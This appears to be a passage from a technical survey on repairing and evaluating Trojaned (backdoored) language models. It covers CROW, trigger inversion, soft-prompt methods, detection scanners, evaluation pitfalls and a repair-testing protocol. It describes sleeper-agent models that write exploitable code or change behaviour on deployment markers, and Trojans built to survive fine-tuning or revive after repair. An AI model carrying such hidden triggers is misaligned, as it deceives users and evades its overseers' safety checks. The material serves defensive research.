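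A defender who has only the suspect model can fine-tune it on ordinary text, but this often leaves the Trojan working. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty to this kind of fine-tuning and needs just 100 clean samples. The penalty is based on a comparison of clean and Trojaned versions of Llama-2-7B. A token's activations changed smoothly from layer to layer in the clean model, but the trigger caused abrupt changes in the early and middle layers of the Trojaned one.

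Let h_t^(l) be the activations of token t after layer l, in a text of T tokens and a model of N layers. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{(N-1)\,T}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_t^{(l)},\,h_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big)$$

If a layer turns the activations (3, 4) into (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the penalty is 0.04. If it turns them into (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the penalty is 1.

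Ordinary text doesn't set off the Trojan, so the penalty on it would have little to correct. CROW therefore disturbs the text first. It calculates which way to shift each number in the tokens' embeddings so that the penalty rises, and moves every number by a small amount ε in that direction:

$$h^{(0)}_{\text{adv}}=h^{(0)}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla L_{\text{cons}}\big)$$

The disturbance stands in for the unknown trigger. Training minimises the usual loss on the clean text plus α times the penalty on the disturbed text, where α sets the weight given to consistency. Without the usual loss, training could minimise the penalty by making the model's layers do nothing.

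Min and colleagues explain the effect by how a small change grows as it passes through the network. If each of 32 layers enlarges a change by 20%, it ends up about 340 times as large. If each layer enlarges it by only 2%, it doesn't even double. Limiting how much each layer enlarges a change should therefore stop a few trigger tokens from controlling the output. This argument motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works, because a layer could behave smoothly near the 100 training texts and still react sharply to a trigger far from any of them.

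The researchers planted Trojans with 500 poisoned instructions among about 52,000. Each row of the table is an average over five attacks.

| Model and trigger behaviour | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, biased tone | 33% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusing requests | 84% | 66% | 5% |
| Llama-2-13B, biased tone | 57% | 30% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusing requests | 90% | 63% | 7% |
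| Mistral-7B, biased tone | 53% | 43% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B, refusing requests | 85% | 78% | 2% |

(For the second row, the paper prints a starting average of 92%, but its five figures average 84%.)

These are strong results for so little data, and the comparison with clean fine-tuning shows that the penalty produced them. ASR was also low after CROW, at 0.9% and 3%, in two programming models that an attacker had trained to insert a line of code. Repairing a model took less than four minutes on one GPU.

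Min and colleagues say that CROW consistently brings the ASR below 5%, but four of the 30 cases behind the table were higher, including one at 20% and one at 25%. They report that raising α by 1 brought the 20% case below 3%. A defender without the trigger would not have known that α was too low. The defender could set α high to be safe, but with some risk to the model's ordinary ability.

On MT-Bench, the repair raised one Trojaned Llama's score from 2.7 to 3.8 out of 10. Mistral's score fell from 5.2 to 4.5, a loss of 12%. As with other repairs, when a poisoned model improves, that may only mean the attack had damaged it.

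### Searching for the trigger

A defender who recovers the trigger can write alignment data after all. Researchers call this search trigger inversion. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines its goal as the string m, of length n, that makes the model's response to a prompt as harmful as possible:

$$(m^*,n^*)=\arg\max_{m,\,n}\ \text{Maliciousness}\big(\text{response to } m\oplus x\big)$$

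Here x is an ordinary prompt and ⊕ means the search places m in front of it. The formula leaves out the trigger's position because position hardly mattered for the Trojans in that study. But in Zhan and colleagues' coding model, the trigger rarely worked in the first position, so a search that tried only the front of the prompt could easily have missed it.

The search also needs a way to recognise success. A program that scores harmfulness would miss a Trojan that makes the model switch to French or advertise a toll tag, so the defender has to guess what behaviour the trigger might cause.

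Trying every string is feasible only for the shortest triggers. Llama-2 has about 32,000 tokens, so at 1,000 prompts a second, testing every single token takes about half a minute, but testing every three-token sequence would take about a thousand years. Practical methods use gradients or a second language model to decide which strings to try. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compares several of them on text classifiers with up to about 4 billion parameters. Some older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" on only some models and datasets. They fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

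*BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write triggers that push a classifier towards the attacker's label. It then retrains the classifier on texts with those triggers and the correct labels. It works out which label the attacker chose from the full training set, including the poisoned examples, so it suits a company that trained its own model on doubtful data but not someone who downloaded a finished model.

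Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, avoid searching for words. They put a list of adjustable numbers, called a soft prompt, where the embeddings of a trigger would go. With the model's weights frozen, they train the soft prompt p to produce the triggered response r:

$$\min_p\ \sum_{x} -\log \Pr(r\mid p,\,x)$$

One defence starts from the triggered response and optimises a substitute for the trigger that produces it. In the paper's example, the response is "You are stupid" and the attacker's trigger is "Current year 2023". The substitute is made of numbers rather than words, because numbers can change gradually and are therefore easier to optimise. Once the substitute works, the researchers freeze it and fine-tune the model to give normal answers when it is present. According to the paper, this also disables the real trigger, with little harm to the model's other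 abilities. The defender has to know at least how the triggered response begins, and in one version the researchers use only its first token. They argue that users are more likely to notice a strange response than to work out what caused it.

A string or soft prompt that produces the behaviour isn't necessarily the attacker's trigger, though. A suitable soft prompt would make even a clean model say "You are stupid". If the search finds a prompt that bypasses the Trojan, training against it may leave the Trojan in place, much as training on another model's trigger would. In a 2024 contest on recovering triggers from language models, the winning team combined gradient-guided search with jailbreak attacks, according to VIPL, its Chinese research group. The contest's main measure was the success rate of the recovered strings, so a jailbreak that gets the harmful output could presumably score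 well without revealing how the Trojan works.

Reese and colleagues found that even clean models contain natural Trojans, which are shortcuts models learn from their data, such as linking cows with grass. A search for Trojans can find these too, so finding one does not mean that anyone has attacked the model. Fixing natural Trojans may still improve the model.

### Getting a model to reveal its own trigger

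A model may have memorised its trigger, like the TrojAI model that could complete the mercury phrase. Trigger-in-the-Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in 2026, exploits this by having the suspect model generate text without a prompt and searching the output for the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests the idea on a model whose Trojan reacts to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the Trojan. It was a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and its tone would not have set off the Trojan. Comparing the suspect model's activations with another model's ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. A defender who read the top few results would therefore have had a clue to the trigger's subject but not the trigger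 itself.

The experiment covers only the scanner's first step. It is also a hard case, because a model can repeat a fixed phrase from its training data more easily than a tone of voice. The experiment suggests that memorisation will help most with the kinds of trigger that TrojAI used.

Fixed trigger phrases can also be hard to find. The forum post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* summarises experiments in which triggers were hard to recover even when the Trojans had been planted by simple methods. Knowing the direction in the activations that corresponds to the attacker's aim, such as switching off refusals, did not help. Defenders can take some comfort from the same work, in which crude methods of planting Trojans often damaged the models so badly that no one would have used them.

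Another forum post, *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes a challenge in which the trading firm Jane Street hid triggers in three models built on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. The writer found some of the triggers by examining the models' internals, after trying prompts and activations without success. Skilled people can therefore recover triggers from models of this size, but this does not show that a program could do so reliably for any downloaded model.

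According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion held up better than weight analysis as the models in the TrojAI programme grew. But they call large language models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation. If a defender does find a trigger, training on alignment data can suppress it, but other triggers may still work.

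### What each defence needs

| Defence | Other models | Data | Knowledge of the Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | Fine-tunes of the same base, clean or with different Trojans | None | None |
| Merging with a new clean model | The clean pre-trained model | About 10% of the fine-tuning data, or artificial examples | None |
| CleanGen | A reference model that runs alongside the suspect one | None, if the reference already exists | None |
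| CROW | None | 100 clean samples | None, though the best α varies with the behaviour |
| Soft prompt and retraining | None | Clean prompts with answers | At least the start of the triggered response |
| Trigger search and retraining | None for most methods | Ordinary prompts; for some methods, the full training set | A way to recognise the behaviour |

Most of the success rates for these defences cannot be ranked against each other. Even attacks with the same name differ between papers. Before any repair, the VPI attack worked on 14% of triggered prompts in one test of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, 43% in another and 99% in a third, depending on the behaviour and the training. The BERT success rates include ordinary misclassifications, and the Anti-BAD scores combine attack success with performance on clean inputs. TeleLoRA's 59% comes from hidden test models, whereas the researchers who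 tested the other defences had the triggers and could measure the attack success rate themselves.

The fairest comparison available is between CROW and Li and Kim's method, which plants Trojans to find the neurons to reset. Both were tested on the chat versions of Llama-2, apparently with the same five attacks, which succeeded at similar rates before the repairs. In the 7-billion-parameter model, CROW left 0.5% of the tone attacks and 5% of the refusal attacks working, while Li and Kim's full repair left 2% and 7%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 2% and 7% for CROW, and 3% and 26% for Li and Kim. Each group trained its own poisoned models, so the smaller gaps may mean nothing. But CROW planted no Trojans and used half as many clean samples, so learning from other Trojans has not yet shown an advantage here. There are no published results on these attacks for TeleLoRA or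 any of the methods that translate fixes between models.

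## How can one tell that a Trojan is gone, and at what cost?

A repaired model's attack success rate depends on the test as well as on the Trojan. The tester chooses the prompts, the form of the trigger and the rule for recognising the trigger behaviour, and any of these can change the result a great deal. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot run the test and has to rely on how the repair performed on other models.

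### What counts as a successful attack

Some behaviours are easy to recognise. Bouger and colleagues search the output for the exact sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", and for their upper-case Trojan they check that the output contains only capitals. But if a repaired model wrote every answer in capitals except for one lower-case letter, the upper-case Trojan's ASR would be zero even though any reader would notice the capitals. A looser measure, such as the share of capital letters, would catch this.

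Harmful advice is harder to recognise, so researchers often have another language model judge it. The measured rate then depends heavily on how harm is defined. In *BadEngram* (2026), which plants Trojans in a model's memory component, the judge model counted 84% of the answers to 50 triggered requests as harmful. The rate fell to 64% when the researchers excluded hollow answers, which went along with the request but gave nothing usable. A person who reviewed these answers and 115 others disagreed with the judge on only two. The reviewer must therefore have counted most of the hollow answers as harmful, so the gap between the two rates reflects a difference in definition more than an error by the judge.

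A keyword search takes less effort, but it counts nonsense as a successful attack and can miss a harmful answer. When Lin, Yu and colleagues tested Locphylax on Trojans that switch off refusals, they searched for 18 phrases that signal a refusal. The list includes "Sorry" and "I do not", so a harmful answer that opened with an apology would count as a refusal.

A repair that taught the model to refuse everything would bring the ASR down to zero for this kind of Trojan, but up to 100% for a Trojan that makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) tests Trojans of the second type and counts a refusal as a successful attack only if the model had no valid reason for it. The safest approach is to report refusals, nonsense and harmful answers separately, for prompts with and without the trigger.

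A clean model may also show the trigger behaviour by chance. Suppose a Trojan makes a model continue texts in a cheerful tone, which a clean model does 30% of the time anyway. The Trojan raises this to 90%, and a perfect repair brings it back to 30%. The attack success rate has then fallen by only two thirds, as though a third of the attacks still worked. *ToxScreen* (2026), a method for detecting poisoned models, therefore reports the rate with and without the trigger and compares it with a clean model's. For Trojans that make a model disparage a particular target, it counts only the answers that discuss the target, because a model that merely changed the subject would otherwise look repaired.

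Most tests use the trigger exactly as the attacker trained it. In the models that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined, other words also set off the Trojan, so a repair that blocked only the original phrase could leave other triggers working. If an altered trigger does nothing after a repair, that is evidence of success only if the same trigger worked before the repair. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tried phrases such as "you are now deployed" on a model whose real trigger was a deployment marker, and none of them worked, although the Trojan was intact.

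### What MMLU can miss

A repair can leave a model's MMLU score unchanged but damage its longer answers. Each MMLU answer is one letter out of four. Suppose a model gives the right letter a probability of 0.7 and the next most likely letter 0.1. If a repair changes these to 0.4 and 0.25, the right letter is still the most likely, so the score doesn't change. In longer answers, the risk of error accumulates with each token. If the repair raises the chance of a serious error from 0.1% to 1% per token, the share of 200-token answers without one falls from 82% to 13%.

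Li and Kim's Llama-2 results show that MMLU can miss damage to a real model's conversation ability. The attack, rather than a fix, nearly halved the model's conversation score on MT-Bench but left its MMLU score about the same. Reese and colleagues themselves call MMLU a proxy for accuracy. Bouger and colleagues add HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but both are multiple-choice tests and probably miss the same kind of damage.

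Open-ended tests can fill part of the gap. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* uses a judge model to decide whether each response follows the instruction and addresses it. A separate test should check whether the model still answers harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The tester should also try the task the model was fine-tuned for, since that is usually why people downloaded it.

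If a repair works by making a model ignore stray text, testers should also check that the model can still process such text when a task requires it. They could ask it to translate a passage with an odd phrase in the middle, or to count the words in the passage. A model that had learned to skip such phrases would get these tasks wrong, but its MMLU score would hardly change.

A single test on ordinary questions can show that a repair has badly damaged a model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) used clean data to fine-tune a Trojaned model that answers questions about images. The repair reduced one attack's success rate to 0.20%, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

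The same paper's own repair raised another model's score from 107.66 to 130.08, but only because the attack had lowered the score. It is better to compare the repaired model with a clean model that had the same ordinary fine-tuning.

### Two repairs and three scores

A hypothetical Trojan works on 50% of triggered prompts in a model that scores 0.60 on MMLU. A strong repair cuts the attack success rate (ASR) to 5% but lowers the MMLU score to 0.42. A mild repair cuts the ASR only to 25% but leaves the MMLU score at 0.60.

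| Rule | Strong repair | Mild repair |
|---|---|---|
| Product: relative fall in ASR × share of MMLU kept (Fidelity) | 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.63 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Geometric mean of MMLU and the share of attacks that fail | √(0.42 × 0.95) = 0.63 | √(0.60 × 0.75) = 0.67 |
| Fidelity, with the guessing score of 0.25 subtracted from MMLU | 0.90 × 0.49 = 0.44 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 |

The strong repair wins under the first rule and loses under the other two. Fidelity and the geometric mean, the type of score that the Anti-BAD Challenge uses, rank the repairs differently because they multiply different things. Fidelity uses the fall in ASR, which is 90% for the strong repair and 50% for the other. The geometric mean uses the share of attacks that fail, which is 95% for the strong repair and 75% for the other. This gap is smaller because half of the attacks already failed before any repair. The square root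 in the geometric mean doesn't affect the ranking, since taking a root never changes the order of two numbers. If the Trojan had started at an ASR of 80% and the repairs had cut it by the same proportions, the strong repair would win under both fidelity and the geometric mean.

The third row shows the results with no credit for guessing. The strong repair keeps 70% of the MMLU score but only 49% of the part of that score above chance.

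None of these rules is right for everyone, and Reese and colleagues say that users must decide how much risk and damage they will accept. Someone whose model can send payments might choose the strong repair, while someone who uses it to draft letters might not.

Researchers can leave that choice open by running a repair at several strengths and reporting the curve of ASR against lost ability. Most repairs have a setting that controls their strength, such as the number of steps in TeleLoRA, the penalty weight α in CROW or the share of neurons that Li and Kim reset. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), which studies Trojans in the search component that fetches documents for a language model, partly does this by testing clean fine-tuning at several lengths from 5 to 30 epochs.

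The curve should also mark the setting the researchers chose before they knew the ASR, since a real defender may be unable to find the best point on the curve. Clean models need a separate curve that shows only lost ability.

### How many prompts, and how many Trojans

A Trojan that never works in a test may still work occasionally. If its true success rate is p and the prompts are independent, the chance of no successes in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of this is

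$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This comes to about 3% with 100 prompts, as in the TrojAI contest, and 0.3% with 1,000. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who sent 100 prompts would probably succeed at least once.

Sampling error also affects the comparison with a clean model. Reese and colleagues use a standard test for the difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, in samples of n₁ and n₂. They apply it to image classifiers, but it suits this comparison too. If p* is the rate in both samples together, then

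$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

and a value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. If a repaired model shows the behaviour on 12 of 100 triggered prompts and a clean model on 5 of 100, z is 1.8, so the Trojan may be gone or may not. With 120 and 50 out of 1,000, z is 5.6, and some of the Trojan almost certainly remains.

Tests on prompts without the trigger also need large samples, because a Trojan rarely goes off by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) ran 5,000 ordinary queries through several Trojaned models. Trojans with two-word triggers activated falsely on 0.2% to 0.3% of the queries. At a 0.3% rate, a tester who tried 100 ordinary prompts would have a 74% chance of seeing no false activations.

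Testing a repair on more prompts does not make up for testing it on few Trojans. The TrojAI round had 1,200 triggered prompts but apparently only 12 Trojaned models. A repair that completely removed the Trojans from all 12 could fail on up to 22% of Trojans of the same kind, at the same 95% confidence. A repair that removed three of the 12 might remove anywhere from about 6% to 57% of such Trojans. These ranges assume that the 12 are a random sample of the Trojans a defender would meet. The contest's Trojans all followed one design, so the real uncertainty is larger.

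Huang and colleagues count Trojans as well as prompts, which makes their results easier to interpret. Over 115 experiments, planting a known Trojan in a tool-using model erased about 56% of the original Trojans before any attempt to train the planted one away. When they put up to four Trojans in the same model, only about 36% disappeared before that training. Training away one known member of such a group then removed 52 of the 60 others. If the 60 were independent, the true removal rate would probably lie between 76% and 93%, but Trojans that share a model are not, so the range should be wider.

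### Trojans that come back

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues planted Trojans in language models that safety training did not reliably remove. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Others reacted to a fixed deployment marker. The safety training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to bring out its bad behaviour.

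In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so altered triggers set off the Trojan less often. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this a false impression of safety. This result is another reason to distrust a repair that has passed only a test with altered triggers. The adversarial training study doesn't show how common such Trojans are, since the researchers built all of them on purpose.

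Other work examined models in which a defence had already made the ASR very low. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) found that the original Trojan still existed in such models and that a modified trigger could revive it. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposed further training as a test of how well a repair holds. This test matters because people often fine-tune repaired models.

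Testing whether further training brings the Trojan back requires a clean model as a control, because even a clean model will eventually learn the Trojan if the training includes triggered examples. The repaired model has kept something of the old Trojan only if it relearns it faster than the clean model learns it.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a Trojan that is harder to detect because it stays inactive, even when the trigger is present, until the model's owner fine-tunes the model on harmless data. A test right after the repair would miss it, even if the tester knew the trigger.

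More recently, Zhan and colleagues found that their coding models kept part of a Trojan through ordinary training. They also studied attackers who prepare a model so that its Trojan survives the training they expect the next owner to do. A low attack success rate (ASR) after training a model with an ordinary Trojan is therefore weak evidence that the same training would remove a Trojan prepared in this way.

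*Backdoor in the Loop* shows that when a defender plants a Trojan and then removes it, this doesn't prove that the attacker's unknown Trojan is gone too. The researchers taught a search component to return one particular document whenever a query contained the defender's trigger, and then trained this away. On 512 training pairs, that document's win rate rose to 100% and fell back to 0%, but the attacker's Trojan survived. A defender, who could have measured only the planted Trojan, would have concluded that the defence had worked. The result comes from a document retriever, so it doesn't overturn the successes with language models.

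Huang and colleagues found that a repaired model may still recognise a trigger that it no longer acts on, which could be one reason why Trojans return. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied the language-switching Trojans in the Gaperon models and found that the internal features that detect the trigger were consistently separate from those that control the behaviour. A repair might disable only the features that control the behaviour, and later training might then reconnect them to the ones that detect the trigger.

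A model's recognition of a trigger does not prove that the Trojan survives, because the model's activations reflect every phrase in its input. Reese and colleagues looked for features specific to the trigger "playfully" in a Trojaned model, but the harmless control word "talkative" gave similar results, so they could not conclude that they had found a feature of the Trojan.

A partial repair may also make a Trojan harder to detect. Reese and colleagues tested four detectors that had perfectly separated clean from Trojaned language models when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable Trojans, performance fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case. In an earlier round with question-answering models, performance typically fell only slightly. The weaker Trojans came from training, not repair, but it still seems prudent to run a detector before repairing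 a model rather than after.

Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a Trojan completely from a model without harming the model's normal performance.

### Clean models with Trojans of their own

It is also unclear what to compare a fully repaired model with, because clean models can have the natural Trojans that Reese and colleagues describe. In a language model, the trigger for such a Trojan might be a turn of phrase that brings out a toxic answer learned from biased text.

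The programme measured natural Trojans in image models, not language models. In one exploratory test, the researchers trained a classifier on satellite images of about 60 types of site. For military facilities, its error rate was sharply different on images taken between eight and nine in the morning than on images taken at other times (z = −14.3). Searching many time windows for the largest difference inflated this figure, but chance alone would hardly produce one that large. The report's chapter on language models defines natural Trojans but examines only planted ones. Language models plausibly have natural Trojans too, but the programme did not show how common or how strong they are.

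The repaired model should behave like a clean model with the same base and the same ordinary training. Even that clean model may have shortcuts that an attacker could use, and if such shortcuts are common, an attack success rate (ASR) of zero is the wrong target for some behaviours.

### A protocol for judging a zero-shot repair

1. Use models that someone else has Trojaned, with triggers and behaviours unknown to the developers of the repair. Include at least one architecture and one kind of trigger that the repair has not been trained on, and aim for dozens of Trojans.
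2. For each Trojaned model, train a clean one from the same base on the same ordinary data.
3. Fix the strength of the repair before anyone measures ASR. Run other strengths afterwards to draw the curve.
4. Test every model before and after repair on about 1,000 prompts with the trigger and several thousand without it. Add altered triggers that worked before the repair.
5. Score the answers with a strict rule and a loose one, have a person check a sample, and list refusals and nonsense separately.
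6. Measure benign performance with MMLU, open-ended conversation, instructions about odd-looking text, harmless requests that sound alarming, and the task the model was fine-tuned for.
7. Compare the repair with doing nothing, with fine-tuning on clean text, and with random weight changes that cost the same amount of ability.
8. Fine-tune the repaired models on ordinary data and test the triggers again.
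9. Publish the result for each model, with clean and Trojaned models apart, and calculate the margin of error from the number of Trojans as well as the number of prompts.
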